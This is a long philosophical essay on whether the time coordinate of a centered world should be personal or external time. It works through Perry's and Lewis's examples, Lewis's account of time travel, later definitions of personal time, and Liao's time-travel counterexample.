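# Personal Time and External Time in Self-Locating Belief

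## What is a center, and what is its time coordinate for?

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about one's own place in the world, such as who one is, where one is, and what time it is. Philosophers contrast them with beliefs about what the world is like, such as the belief that a certain glue dissolves in acetone. They often model self-locating beliefs using centered worlds, each of which is a complete way things could be together with a marked position inside it, called the center. A center is usually described as a subject and a time. The time seems easy to specify, since in everyday life there appears to be only one candidate for it.

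### What the shopper learns

The standard example comes from *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (Perry 1979). Perry noticed a trail of sugar in a supermarket and pushed his cart along it around a tall counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail got thicker with every lap. Eventually Perry realized that the torn sack was in his own cart, so he stopped and rearranged the sack.

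Perry would have put his new belief as "I am making a mess", and it is hard to say what this belief is without the word "I". He already believed, correctly, that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. Coming to believe that John Perry was making a mess would explain why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which again uses "I". A longer description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi", fails for the same reason. Perry might also have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different store, and then the belief about the bearded philosopher would be false, although he was right that he was making a mess. Pointing doesn't help either. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the counter in which he sees himself without recognizing himself. He could point at the reflection and truly say "he is making a mess", but he would speed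 up to catch the man instead of stopping.

This is a problem for a simple and attractive theory of belief. On this theory, a person believes a proposition, which is the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could be) where the belief is true. To learn something is to rule out worlds. But suppose Perry already knew everything about the supermarket, including that John Perry was in it with a torn sack. When he realizes that he is that man, he rules out no worlds. *What Are Centered Worlds?* (Liao 2012) describes him as discovering which possible individual he is. A description of the world that doesn't use "I" leaves this open, however long it is.

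Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, gives an extreme case. Two gods know exactly which world they inhabit, so they know every proposition that is true there. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Lewis argues that a god could still be ignorant of this even if there were a second world just like theirs except that the gods had traded places. An opponent might say that each god simply doesn't know which of these worlds is his, but Lewis lets the god know that he doesn't live in the second one. The god still doesn't know which of the two mountains in his own world he lives on. If that is right, drawing finer distinctions between worlds will never be enough to capture what he doesn't know.

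The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) explains why arguments from ignorance tend to need cases as unusual as the two gods. Ordinary people nearly always have some description that they take to fit only themselves, and information about whoever fits that description will seem to remove their ignorance. Arguments from differences in behavior can use much more ordinary cases. Two hikers agree that a bear is attacking one of them while the other looks on, and they agree about which is which, but one curls up in a ball and the other runs for help.

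Time raises the same problem. Lewis gives the example of an insomniac who lies awake through the night of 13–14 February 1978, wondering what time it is. He knows that he is a man who spends that night awake and wondering, so he can locate his life as a whole, but he doesn't know that it is now 3:49 a.m. Lewis concludes that the believer in this case is a brief slice of the man. The slice at 3:49 can place the man correctly in history without knowing which of the man's slices it is. Perry's example for "now" is a professor who has believed all along that the department meeting starts at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, and then he suddenly gets up. His belief that the meeting starts at noon hasn't changed, but he gets up because he has come to believe that it starts now.

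### Two recipes for a center

Lewis compares knowledge of the world to a portable map that lacks a dot for "location of this map". Such a map can be accurate, but nobody can tell from it alone where they are. A centered world is like the map with the dot added. The literature has two standard ways of specifying the dot.

The older one goes back to Quine's *Propositional Objects* (1968). As Lewis reports it, Quine considered a cat that is running from a dog and wants to get onto a roof. If he wants a set of worlds, it is unclear which worlds belong to it, because some contain many similar cats, one safe on a roof and another in a dog's jaws, and such a world seems to belong both to what the cat wants and to what he fears. Quine suggested pairing each world with a point in spacetime, so that a center is a list of four coordinates (x, y, z, t), three for place and one for time. The world is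 centered on a cat when the point falls at the center of gravity of the cat's pineal gland. The cat then wants the world centered on the cat on the roof and fears the same world centered on the cat in the dog's jaws. Quine ended up preferring a different theory.

Using spacetime points as centers is a problem if two subjects can be in the same place at the same time. Liao imagines a conscious ghost who occupies exactly the same position as Perry in the supermarket. Perry and the ghost then share a center, although only Perry is making a mess. Denying that such ghosts are possible is a substantive metaphysical claim, and it would be strange if we needed it to describe what a shopper believes. Lewis had noticed the problem in a parenthesis and proposed pairing the world with one of its inhabitants instead.

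On the account that most philosophers now credit to Lewis, a center consists of a subject and a time. A centered world is a triple (w, i, t), where w is a world, i is a subject who persists through time, and t is a moment. The moment t is usually read as a moment of external time, which is time itself, as measured by a good clock in the surrounding world. This reading works well for nearly every purpose, but it needs care in stories where a time traveler meets a younger self.

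Liao doubts that Lewis ever held this view, and the evidence is fairly good. In later work Lewis assigned beliefs to stages, where a stage is a subject as it is at one moment of its life. If the center is a stage, it needs no separate time coordinate, because choosing the stage already settles when it occurs. But part of the question about time remains. Ninan (2009), in *Persistence and the First-Person Perspective*, notes that those who deny that people consist of momentary stages can take a stage to be a pair of a continuing object and a time, which brings back the time coordinate. Even someone who accepts momentary stages as basic has to say which come earlier and what else is going on when each occurs.

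Lewis's official theory takes the objects of belief to be properties and doesn't use centers. Lewis treats a property as the set of all possible beings that have it, and to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. To believe that the glue dissolves in acetone, for example, is to ascribe to oneself the property of inhabiting a world where it does. Every proposition has exactly one matching property of this kind. But many properties, such as making a mess or being at 3:49 a.m., match no proposition, because some inhabitants of a world have them and others don't. Perry comes to ascribe the first to himself, and the insomniac's slice fails to ascribe the second to itself.

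Translating between properties and centered worlds is easy. For any property F, collect the triples

{(w, i, t) : subject i has F at time t in world w}.

Conversely, any set of triples determines a property, the one shared by exactly those subjects at those times in those worlds. (This assumes that there is a property for every such set, which Lewis accepted.) So the two versions serve nearly the same purpose. *Primitive Self-Ascription* discusses a difference that talk of centered worlds tends to hide. Lewis takes self-ascription to be a basic relation, not a matter of ascribing a property to some person who turns out to be oneself. A set of triples leaves that relation out because it describes only what the subject believes.

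Another difference matters more for the topic of time. Lewis considers only properties that a thing has or lacks outright, so he speaks of segments of a person where others would speak of a person at a time. Picking out a segment already settles the time, whereas the triple has a separate time coordinate that has to be specified.

Perry never adopted either version. He kept ordinary propositions as the things people believe and distinguished them from belief states, the conditions of a person that lead to action. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same belief state and will look in their own cart, but each believes something about a different person. Lewis thought this worked as well as his own proposal but was needlessly complicated. Perry's scheme also requires a time, because what someone believes by being in a given state depends on who they are and when they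 are in it.

### Four jobs for one coordinate

The letter t takes up one place in the triple, but theories of self-locating belief rely on it for at least four different things.

One job of the time coordinate t is to pick out a situation. Perry chasing the sugar and Perry rearranging the sack are the same person in the same world, so a center consisting only of a world and a person would be the same for both. For this purpose t is just a label, and arbitrary serial numbers would do as long as no two situations of the same subject had the same number.

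A label is not enough to determine what is true "now." Perry discusses rules like these: "I am tired now" is true for a person a at a time t if and only if a is tired at t, and "You will be tired" is true for a at t if and only if the person whom a is addressing at t is tired at some later time. Perry argues that such rules can't explain action on their own. The professor could write "My meeting starts now" on the board and believe for hours that the sentence is true for him at noon, without getting out of his chair. But the rules do show that t has to connect the professor's state of mind with events down the hall, since the meeting starts at noon for everyone in the department. Serial numbers for his thoughts could do this only with a table that matched each number to whatever else was happening.

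The time coordinate also orders earlier and later beliefs. Perry observes that as noon approaches and passes, one goes from "the meeting will begin" to "the meeting is beginning" to "the meeting has begun". All along one believes the same thing about noon, but the appropriate action changes from preparing to moving to apologizing. Any rule for carrying beliefs forward has to assume some order among these states. Perry's example of how this can go wrong is Rip Van Winkle, who sleeps for twenty years and wakes up in the belief states he fell asleep in, including the one he would express by saying he is a young man. His last belief before sleeping and his first on waking are twenty years apart on the calendar but adjacent in the sequence of his waking beliefs.

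Order matters to desire as well. Lewis, writing during graduate admissions, looked forward to the evening when he could sit by the fire and think "Thank goodness that's over!" He already knew the date the chore would end, so his pleasure that evening would be about being located after it.

Last, centered worlds supply the units over which to spread credence, or degree of belief expressed as a probability. Lewis thought that decision theory would need very little change to accommodate self-locating belief, since one could distribute probability over centered worlds instead of worlds and leave the rest as it was. He illustrated the need for this with an amnesiac, lost in a library, who has worked out that he is either at Stanford, where the way out is down, or in Harvard's Widener Library, where it is up. The amnesiac has also learned from the books that there is a lost amnesiac in each building.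 Suppose both men go down. The man at Stanford gets out and the man at Widener doesn't. Because both outcomes belong to the same world, probabilities for whole worlds don't determine how likely the amnesiac is to be the one who gets out.

The insomniac faces the same kind of problem, with moments instead of libraries. Suppose he is sure only that it is between midnight and six. It seems natural for him to give each of the six hours a credence of one sixth. This requires a metric, a measure of how much time lies between one moment and another, because labels and an order aren't enough to make the six hours equal. Lewis's proposal specifies what the probabilities are assigned to, but not how large they should be. If the insomniac's mind had run at half speed until three o'clock, it wouldn't be obvious that equal stretches on the bedroom clock should still get equal credence.

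In the insomniac's actual bedroom, one clock can do all of this. *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (Lewis 1976) distinguishes external time, which is time itself, from personal time, which is roughly what a traveler's wristwatch measures. A traveler whose watch advances one hour during the journey may step out a century before she left.

Her watch and the calendar order her beliefs differently and put different amounts of time between them, but the triple contains only one time. Asking which of the two times belongs there assumes that a single clock must do all four jobs, which is open to question.

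## What is personal time?

Lewis introduced personal time to solve the puzzle of how a time traveler's departure and arrival can be both an hour apart and a century apart.

### One dimension or two

Lewis objects to explaining time travel by giving time two dimensions, like a plane, because the result isn't time travel as we know it from stories. On this account, two events could be an hour apart along one dimension and a century apart along the other. Ordinary lives would run diagonally across the plane, covering an hour of one dimension for every hour of the other, and a time traveler's life would bend. A woman who revisits her childhood expects to find her playmates there, but on the plane she would share their position along only one dimension, so she wouldn't meet them.

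Lewis didn't claim that two-dimensional time was impossible. He was harsher in lectures from 1971, quoted in Bernstein's *Paradoxes of Time Travel to the Future* (2022), where he called the extra dimension unparsimonious and argued that the reasons for adding it would equally justify adding another, and so on without end. Bernstein defends the extra dimension, which she calls hypertime. She replies that a traveler who arrives in 1988 has reached the real 1988, wherever the traveler is in hypertime. Lewis wasn't sure how substantive the dispute was. In a 1972 letter to Jack Meiland, who had proposed a two-dimensional theory, he wondered whether Meiland's second dimension was really any different from personal time.

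In his own answer, Lewis keeps a single timeline and adds a second way of counting along it. He thinks of a person as a streak through spacetime, made up of stages. Most people's streaks run steadily toward the future. A traveler to the past has a zigzag streak, a traveler to the future has a stretched one, and someone who jumps instantaneously has a streak with a break in it. External time gives each stage a date, and personal time gives it a place in the traveler's life. Her departure and arrival are a century apart by date and an hour apart in her life, which is no more contradictory than two towns being ten miles apart by air and thirty by road.

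### From the wristwatch to the functional definition

The traveler's wristwatch is only a rough guide to her personal time, because watches go wrong. Lewis remarks that his own watch often disagreed with external time, although he was not a time traveler. A badly regulated watch measures neither external time nor its owner's personal time.

Lewis defines personal time functionally, by the role it plays. Ordinary lives show familiar patterns when we arrange their stages by date. Infancy comes first and senility last, memories accumulate, food digests, hair grows, and the hands of watches move around. A time traveler's life doesn't show these patterns when we arrange it by date. Wasserman (2026), in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel: 50 Years Later*, uses the example of Marty, the hero of the film *Back to the Future*, who jumps from 1985 to 1955. Wasserman imagines that Marty spends a week in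 1955 and then returns to the exact time and place of his departure. Someone watching in 1985 would see Marty age by a week in an instant, with longer hair and fingernails. According to Lewis, exactly one assignment of coordinates to the stages of such a life restores the usual patterns, apart from the arbitrary choice of where to put zero, and that assignment is the traveler's personal time.

It helps to write c(p) for the external time at which the stage with personal time p occurs. For someone who never travels in time, c(p) = p + k, where the constant k depends only on where we start counting. For Marty, let p count from his departure and let d be the date on which he leaves. Then

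- c(p) = d + p before he leaves (p < 0);
- c(p) = d − 30 years + p during his week in the past (0 ≤ p < 7 days);
- c(p) = d − 7 days + p from his return onward (p ≥ 7 days).

After Marty returns, his personal time and the calendar run at the same rate again, but he will always be a week older than the age calculated from his birth date.

Other journeys change the slope of c instead of making it jump. One of Bernstein's travelers takes an hour of personal time to move forward a year, so c rises by 8,760 hours for every hour of p. Another takes an hour to move back an hour. The amounts match, so she counts as a time traveler only because c falls while p rises. A difference in either amount or direction is enough for time travel.

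Lewis's definition compares a traveler with "a common person". In *The Metaphysics of Mortals*, Gilmore (2016) makes the comparison explicit by defining an object's personal time as whatever stands to the patterns in that object's career as external time stands to the patterns in the career of a typical member of its kind. Suppose a man undergoes as much digestion, cell division, hair growth and change in memory as people typically undergo in two hours, and the stages of these processes cause one another in the right way. Two hours of personal time have then passed for him, even if only a minute of external time has passed. The two hours can also be separated in external time. If the first falls in 2015 and the second in 2050, he has jumped forward in time.

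Lewis thinks we can use ordinary temporal language about personal time as long as we are careful. As the traveler gets ready to leave, we can say "Soon she will be in the past" without contradicting ourselves, because "soon" refers to her personal time and "the past" refers to external time.

### The mountain railway

Lewis compares the traveler's life to a railway that winds through mountains. A place two miles due east of a station may be nine miles down the line. Distance along the track depends on where the track runs in ordinary space, so it is not a fourth dimension of space. In the same way, a traveler's personal time depends on how her stages lie in ordinary time.

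The railway also crosses over itself. It passes under a trestle five miles from the station and over the same trestle two miles later, so one place has two distances along the line. Similarly, when a traveler goes back and talks to her younger self, the conversation happens once on the calendar but twice in her life, at two personal times p₁ and p₂ with c(p₁) = c(p₂). So although each of her personal times has one date, more than one of them can have the same date.

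We can also give personal times to events around the traveler. Lewis's example is a man who dies in ancient Egypt after seventy years of personal time and whose funeral takes place three days later. If we add the two intervals, his funeral comes seventy years and three days after his birth in "extended" personal time. But Lewis warns that the more surrounding events we include, the more of them have several locations, and then extended personal time no longer helps us keep track of the traveler's history.

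Endurantists don't believe in stages. They hold that a person is wholly present at every moment of her life and has no temporal parts. They have trouble with the traveler who sits talking to her younger self while the younger self stands. The same person is in the room twice on the same date, so endurantists can't use the date to explain what makes the older self the one who is sitting. Vieser (2024) notes in *Persistence and Personal Time* that they can appeal to personal time here, just as Lewis's side can in its own difficulties with time travel. They can say that the woman sits at one personal time and stands at another.

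### "It isn't really time"

Having defined personal time, Lewis immediately adds that "It isn't really time". It only plays the role in the traveler's life that time plays in everyone else's. Nor is there one personal time that all travelers share. Lewis wrote to Meiland in 1973, in a letter that Bernstein quotes, "No persons, no personal time", just as without a railway there are no distances down the line. (He was generous about persons, and allowed for person-like animals, robots and deities.)

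Philosophers have since moved away from this position. Valaris and Michael (2015) argue in *Time Travel for Endurantists* that the order we call personal time is causal and shouldn't count as temporal. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Nikk Effingham's book *Time Travel* identifies external time with the personal time of the universe, and Effingham hopes to reduce time to causation by doing so. If he is right, Lewis's contrast between the traveler's time and real time is partly a contrast between the traveler's personal time and the universe's.

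Bernstein has a story that puts pressure on the contrast from another side. A scientist presses the wrong button and sends everything in the universe except her own laboratory 300 years into the future. Intuitively, Bernstein says, the laboratory is on external time and the rest of the universe is on personal time. In most stories the traveler is the exception and the rest of the world sets the standard, but here nearly everything has traveled. Bernstein concludes that a distinction that relies on mere mismatch is unstable. The story doesn't show that the scientist lacks a personal time, since her memories and her digestion proceed as usual. What it makes uncertain is which of the two processes we should call time itself. (Relativity raises a more serious doubt about whether there is a single external time.)

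Even if personal time isn't really time, it may be what matters for thinking. *Time Traveler Confirms Five Minute Hypothesis* (2024) discusses Bertrand Russell's skeptical suggestion that the world began five minutes ago. One might object that nobody could reason through the suggestion in under five minutes, so anyone who has finished doing so knows it is false. The paper argues that reasoning requires personal time, not external time, so a thinker who fit an hour of thought into those five minutes could finish.

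### Defining a person and a clock together

Lewis's account is circular, as he admits. To find a traveler's personal time, we arrange her stages so that the usual patterns appear. This assumes that we already know which stages are hers, which is open to dispute in time travel stories. If she jumps instantly to another date, there is a gap between her stages. We could then describe the stages as belonging to several different people, one of whom vanishes while another, who resembles her as closely as possible, appears at some other date.

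Lewis replies that the pieces belong to one person because they are united in the same way as anyone else's stages. Mental and bodily changes from one stage to the next are mostly gradual, many traits and memories last a lifetime, and each stage is the way it is largely because of the stage just before it. But "next" and "just before" refer to personal time. In external time, the traveler's last stage before a jump and her first stage after may be centuries apart and in reverse order. So personal time and the person each presuppose the other.

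Lewis defines a person and that person's personal time together. As with two equations in two unknowns, we don't need to know who the traveler is before we can work out her clock. Any collection of stages S is a candidate for being a person, and any assignment p of coordinates to those stages is a candidate for being that person's personal time. If the stages, taken in the order and at the intervals that p gives them, show the usual patterns and have the right continuity and causal dependence, then S is a person and p is that person's personal time. Otherwise the pair fails, although S might still succeed with a different p.

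Although the other conditions already demand a lot of resemblance, Lewis adds a causal requirement to rule out cases like that of Fred and Sam. A demon creates Fred out of thin air, apparently in the middle of a life, and chooses his traits at random. Fred lives for a while and dies. Much later, a man named Sam gradually comes to resemble Fred as he was when he was created, and the demon destroys Sam at the moment the resemblance is perfect. If we put Sam's stages before Fred's, they look exactly like the life of one time traveler who was born as Sam, jumped into the past and died as Fred.

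Lewis denies that Sam and Fred are one person or that this is time travel, because Fred's first stages don't depend on Sam's last ones. The match might be a coincidence, or the demon might have remembered Fred and guided Sam toward the resemblance. In the second case there is a causal explanation, but the causation runs from Fred to Sam when it should run from Sam to Fred. The story shows that the familiar patterns aren't sufficient for personal time, and that a subject can be wrong about his own personal time. Fred starts out exactly as Sam was at his last moment, so he presumably seems to remember Sam's life, but he would be mistaken to count those years as his.

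Wasserman observes that Lewis requires causation for personal identity but leaves it out when he characterizes personal time. That is true of the passage about hair and digestion. But when Lewis defines personal identity and personal time together, an assignment of coordinates can succeed only if each stage depends causally on the stages assigned just before it. Causation therefore helps determine personal time too, and Lewis is closer to critics who favor a causal account than his best-known passage suggests.

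### Repairing the clock

Maslen (2024), in *Personal Time and Transmigration Time Travel*, worries that Lewis has stopped treating watches as infallible timekeepers but now treats bodies as infallible instead, even though coffee and stress easily upset the body's timing. Read strictly, Lewis's definition might imply that someone whose digestion slows after a heavy lunch has traveled slightly into the future.

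Maslen considers a counterfactual version of the wristwatch definition, on which personal time is what a good watch would read if it were present at every stage of the person's life. In his 2017 book on time travel, Wasserman had rejected a similar definition as circular, because he took a perfectly functioning clock to be one that correctly tracks personal time. Maslen avoids this circularity by defining a good watch as one that keeps accurate external time whenever nobody is traveling in time.

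Wasserman's other objection is harder to avoid. Suppose the Doctor, the hero of *Doctor Who*, is traveling in his time machine and has a phobia of wearing a watch while he does so. If he were wearing one, he would stop the machine at once, and the watch would agree with external time. The definition then implies that he isn't traveling in time now. Maslen thinks this kind of counterexample doesn't matter for her purposes. That seems fair if the imaginary watch is only meant to indicate which quantity we mean, but a strict definition would have to cover this case too.

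*Lewisian Time Travel in a Relativistic Setting* (Daniels 2014) offers another repair, which keeps Lewis's bodily processes but calibrates them for each person. We look at the closest possible world in which the traveler doesn't travel in time and see how long his processes take there. If he needs a week to grow a full beard in that world, then growing one takes him a week of personal time in nearby worlds where he does travel. A man whose beard grows unusually fast therefore no longer appears to live faster than his neighbors. Maslen calls this the corrected functional definition and thinks Lewis may have intended it.

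Both repairs depend on an assumption that no experiment inside the time machine could check. Daniels has to assume that beards grow at the same rate during time travel as they do at home, and the watch definition requires a similar assumption about the cesium atoms in an atomic clock. Maslen doesn't see how to avoid some assumption of this kind. Bodies in suspended animation raise a related difficulty, and Lewis expressed doubts about such cases in a letter to Jonathan Bennett.

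### Minds that leave their bodies

Maslen's main interest is in stories of "transmigration time travel," where a mind travels without its body. John Perry recalls that when he and his brother Tom were in their early teens, Tom had a theory that there is only one soul in the universe, and that whenever a person dies, it travels back in time and becomes someone else's. Other stories don't need souls. In the television series *Travelers*, people from the future arrive by overwriting the brains of people who are about to die.

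Suppose a man lives from infancy to old age in the usual way, and his mind then jumps back in time and overwrites the brain of an infant. He grows old again in the infant's body, so his life contains two childhoods and two old ages. No ordering of its stages by physical features gives one familiar human life, so Lewis's functional definition fails. Daniels's correction doesn't help because it still relies on physical features such as beards. An imaginary wristwatch doesn't help much either, because there is no obvious way to attach one to a mind.

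The natural response is to define personal time by mental patterns alone, which Maslen calls the solely mental functional definition. The man's memories of his first old age come before his memories of his second childhood, and this puts his stages in a sensible order. Memory isn't enough, however, because people store few new memories while they sleep, and Maslen thinks that personal time should go on passing during the night. She suggests adding other processes that continue in a sleeping brain, such as consolidating memories and listening for loud noises. She also mentions the control of breathing and heartbeat, but concedes that not all background activity in the brain counts as mental, so how much personal time passes in a night depends on which activity we count.

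Tables and chairs can travel in time, but they have no mental patterns to arrange. Plato thought that souls never change, and such a soul would have no mental history to order either. Maslen would prefer one definition that covers everything, so she turns to causation.

### The unchanging electron

Wasserman had arrived at causation through an example from physics. He imagines a single electron in an otherwise empty world and asks whether it is moving normally toward the future or traveling continuously into the past. Lewis's definition doesn't settle the question, because an electron's intrinsic properties never change and every stage has the same negative charge. We can number the stages forward, backward or at double speed without disturbing any pattern. Lewis claimed that only one assignment of coordinates would fit, but here every assignment fits equally well. Gilmore's reference to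 kinds doesn't help, since typical electrons don't change either.

Lewis could perhaps have answered that electrons aren't persons and so don't have personal time. That would be awkward for a general theory of time travel, but less so for a theory of belief, which needs personal time only for believers.

Wasserman instead defines personal time by the causal relations that make something the same thing over time, an idea he credits to Dowe (2000) among others. Marty's hair and memories in 1955 depend on what he was like when he left in 1985. In the same way, each stage of a backward-traveling electron depends on stages that are later in external time. An ordinary electron may look the same at every moment, but each of its stages depends on earlier ones.

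Maslen quotes an objection to this from a review of Wasserman's book. Suppose the unchanging electron enters a wormhole and comes out in the past. It has clearly traveled in time. But causal relations between an object's stages plausibly produce some intrinsic change in the object, and the electron never changes. If so, its stages are not causally related, and it has no personal time that could differ from external time.

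Maslen replies that none of the main theories of causation require change. Some philosophers treat causation as a basic relation that we can't analyze further, and such a relation can hold between two stages that are exactly alike. Others say that one stage causes another if the second would have been different had the first been different, which can be true of an electron that stays the same. A third group asks what would happen to the later stage if we intervened on the earlier one, and this doesn't require change either. The reply seems convincing. A table that stands untouched all night is there in the morning because it was there the evening before, and if someone had burned it at midnight, it would be gone.

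### Aging in reverse

Bernstein offers a harder case for Lewis, because it involves a person. DeShawn is twenty-one when he starts his time machine. He takes twenty years of personal time to travel back twenty years, but the machine makes him a year younger for every year he travels, so he arrives with the body of a one-year-old. In order of date, the journey begins with a baby and ends with a young man, as any childhood does. Bernstein concludes that DeShawn's bodily processes run at the same speed and in the same direction as the rest of the world, although intuitively he has traveled in time.

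The example stipulates that twenty years of personal time pass, but by Lewis's definition DeShawn's aging would make those years run in the opposite direction. Anyone who finds the story intelligible must be ordering DeShawn's life by something other than aging. Bernstein takes this as a reason to bring back hypertime and measures the traveler's journey by its duration along that extra dimension.

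Maslen offers a more modest answer. She thinks that Bernstein has left out what causes what inside the machine, and that the most natural way to complete the story is for DeShawn's older-looking stages to cause his younger-looking ones, as when wrinkles turn into fine lines. The causal order then runs from the man to the baby, against the order of dates, and the causal definition correctly counts the journey as time travel. Lewis's functional definition doesn't clearly settle whether it is, because some of DeShawn's processes have reversed and others haven't, such as opening a door and then walking through it, which has nothing to do with age.

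Maslen checks the answer against *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button*, a film without time travel about a man who is born with an old body and dies as a baby. Benjamin's body gets younger while his digestion works normally, so the bodily patterns conflict again. But earlier stages cause later ones throughout, and he remembers the years when he looked old, so both the causal and the solely mental definitions correctly exclude him. The mental definition works less well for DeShawn, because some mental processes are also part of aging and we don't know which ones the machine has reversed.

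### Order without a metric

The causal definition handles minds, electrons and reversed bodies, but Maslen argues that it has a serious limit because it gives an order of stages but no metric, or measure of the time between them. Suppose she gets into her time machine at ten o'clock to see this morning's sunrise again, and arrives at six after a journey of 56 minutes. Her stages at ten cause her stages at six, so the sunrise comes later in her personal time. But these causal relations don't determine whether the journey took 56 minutes or 57.

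Lewis's coordinates are unique apart from the choice of zero, so if p is a person's personal time, the only other acceptable assignments are p + k, where k is a constant. If we require only that causes come before effects, then f(p) is just as good for any strictly increasing function f. Take three events in one morning: a woman leaves home, reaches her office and eats lunch. The coordinates 0, 1 and 4 put them in the right causal order, and so do 0, 3 and 4. Her commute is shorter than her morning at work on the first assignment and longer on the second. On both, the commute is shorter than the whole stretch from leaving home to lunch, because that stretch includes the commute. Maslen notes that order alone lets us compare the durations of two intervals only when one includes the other.

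The order of a traveler's stages is usually enough to reveal travel to the past, but not travel to the future. If an hour passes on her watch while a century passes outside, her stages cause one another in the same order as they would have if she had stayed at home, so a purely causal definition of personal time doesn't distinguish the two lives.

Gilmore describes a more extreme case, from the philosopher Roy Sorensen, in which a person lives forever in external time but gets only an hour of personal time. The first thirty minutes of his personal time take thirty minutes of external time, the next fifteen take another thirty, the next seven and a half another thirty, and so on. The personal intervals add up to 30 + 15 + 7½ + … = 60 minutes, while the total of the external intervals grows without limit. Sorensen says the man should regard this as being as bad as imminent death. His stages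 come in the same order in personal and external time, so a great deal depends on the metric.

Wasserman is more optimistic about causation. In 2026 he described personal time as "the order and metric" that the identity-making causal relations provide, so causation alone would supply both. But he conceded that he hadn't precisely defined "causal distance", the quantity that the metric would measure. He did say that an instantaneous jump to the future covers no causal distance, because there are no stages between departure and arrival.

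This is hard to extend to the rest of a life. If a life is continuous, counting the causal steps between stages can't distinguish 56 minutes from 57, because both contain infinitely many stages. Measuring how often or how far some causal process has run, such as the vibration of cesium atoms or the growth of a beard, would give a metric, but only by assuming that the process keeps a steady rate, which is what Lewis and Daniels already relied on. Until someone defines causal distance in another way, Maslen's weaker claim is safer.

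Maslen suggests combining the two approaches. Her causal mental definition uses causal links together with the usual patterns of mental life. Unlike the purely causal definition, it doesn't apply to tables or electrons, but that doesn't matter if we want to measure personal time for subjects who have beliefs. The causal links determine which of a subject's thoughts came first. The amount of personal time between them depends on the rates of the mental processes we choose, and as the sleeper example shows, some of these processes can stop while others continue.

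## When does it matter which time a center uses?

For most subjects, including most time travelers, we can use either personal or external time in the center without changing what anyone believes. A short derivation shows why, and where to look for exceptions.

### Changing the label

For a subject i in a world w, let c(p) again be the external time of the stage whose personal time is p. The function c depends on i and w, because time travel can differ between subjects and between worlds. Suppose no two stages of i share a personal time or an external time, so that c(p₁) and c(p₂) differ whenever p₁ and p₂ do. Then (w, i, p) and (w, i, c(p)) pick out the same stage, and we can convert either triple into the other.

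The content of a self-locating belief is a set of centered worlds, namely those at which the belief is true. Let A be such a set, written with personal times, and translate it triple by triple:

A* = {(w, i, c(p)) : (w, i, p) is in A}.

If the supposition holds for every subject in A's worlds, a stage's old triple belongs to A exactly when its new triple belongs to A*. So the belief is true for the same stages as before. Entailments also stay the same, because if A is a subset of B, then A* is a subset of B*. Credences stay the same if we give A* the credence A had.

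Suppose a woman has jumped into the future without knowing how far. She is sure that she is forty in personal time, but the year could be 2100 or 2200, depending on how well the machine worked. With personal times, her two possibilities are (w₁, i, 40) and (w₂, i, 40), so she seems to know the time but not which world is hers. With external times, they are (w₁, i, 2100) and (w₂, i, 2200), so she seems to know neither. The difference is only in notation, since her belief that it is 2100 is true at the first center and false at the second either way.

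Even travel into the past can leave the pairing of personal and external times intact. Marty spends a week in 1955 and returns to the instant he left, but he was born after 1955, so he doesn't live through any date twice.

Relabeling doesn't preserve order or spacing. Marty's week in 1955 comes after his childhood in personal time and before it in external time. Someone who wants to spread credence evenly over a stretch of time has to choose whether to measure it in personal or external time. Order and spacing matter to how beliefs should change and how strong they should be, but the contents of the beliefs are the same under both labels.

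The choice matters to content only if the pairing fails. If two stages of a subject share a date, external time doesn't distinguish them. Personal time has the same problem when two stages share a personal time, as when someone runs a saved program twice from the same point. Some subjects may also have stages with no definite personal time.

### The shopper who travels back

Liao adapts Perry's supermarket case into the main counterexample to external time. At date d, Perry is pushing the cart with the torn sack. When he is older, he travels back to d and stands somewhere else, spilling nothing. If young Perry and old Perry both think "I am making a mess", only young Perry is right.

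On the usual account, a center consists of a persisting person and an external time. Both men are Perry and both exist at d, so they share the center (Perry, d) in the same world. If that centered world belongs to the content of the thought, old Perry's thought comes out true, and if it doesn't, young Perry's comes out false.

The account has the same problem with ignorance. Suppose both men lose their memories and then learn every fact about their world, including that a young Perry and an old Perry both exist at d. Neither can tell which of the two he is. They are like Lewis's two gods, except that they are the same man. But because they share a single center, the account implies that neither has anything left to learn.

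Liao thinks the story is possible. For readers who think time travel is impossible, he offers a weaker version of the objection that applies only when we use centered worlds to model thought and speech. This version is still serious, because a shopper could suspect that the old man by the freezers is himself, back from the future, even if nobody could ever travel in time. He would be distinguishing between being the young man and being the old one, and a model of his beliefs should be able to represent that difference.

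Quine's spacetime points handle this case because the two Perrys stand in different places. But they can't distinguish Perry from Liao's ghost, who occupies the same place as Perry but isn't making a mess.

### Which part of Perry exists at d?

A defender of the usual account might say that the believer is only the temporal part of Perry that exists at d. Liao tries this out with Theodore Sider's definition, on which x is an instantaneous temporal part of y at t if x is a part of y, exists only at t, and overlaps (shares a part with) everything that is part of y at t. The overlap condition keeps Perry's left arm at noon from counting as his temporal part at noon, because the arm doesn't overlap his right foot.

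In the time travel story, this condition gives the wrong result. Young Perry and old Perry are both part of Perry at d, but they don't overlap, so neither is Perry's temporal part at d. Only their sum, a scattered object made up of both bodies, meets the definition. But young Perry's thought that he is making a mess is about himself, not about this object.

Kim and Sakon (2017), in *Instantaneous Temporal Parts and Time Travel*, try to repair the definition. They are writing about how things persist rather than about belief, but the problem is the same. They use a story from Nikk Effingham about another Marty, who is sitting and thinking about the time machine he has just built when a man who looks just like him appears across the room. Marty realizes the man is his future self, steps into the machine, and arrives as that man. Many philosophers who believe in temporal parts hold that a person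 has a property at a time if his temporal part at that time has it. At the moment of arrival, that part would be the sum of the two Martys, so Marty would have four hands and four legs and would be neither sitting nor standing, although we want to say that he is doing both.

One possible repair replaces the overlap condition with a requirement that the part be person-like. This admits each Marty and excludes their sum. But it also makes a momentary part of an unborn child a temporal part of the child's mother, and it isn't clear how to extend the requirement beyond persons. Effingham instead drops the overlap condition, along with the principle that connects a person's properties to those of his temporal parts. Kim and Sakon reply that the sum still counts as a temporal part, although it lacks the right causal history. The sitting Marty is the way he is largely because of how Marty was a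 moment before, and the standing Marty largely because of how Marty was when he stepped into the machine. The sum doesn't depend in this way on either earlier state.

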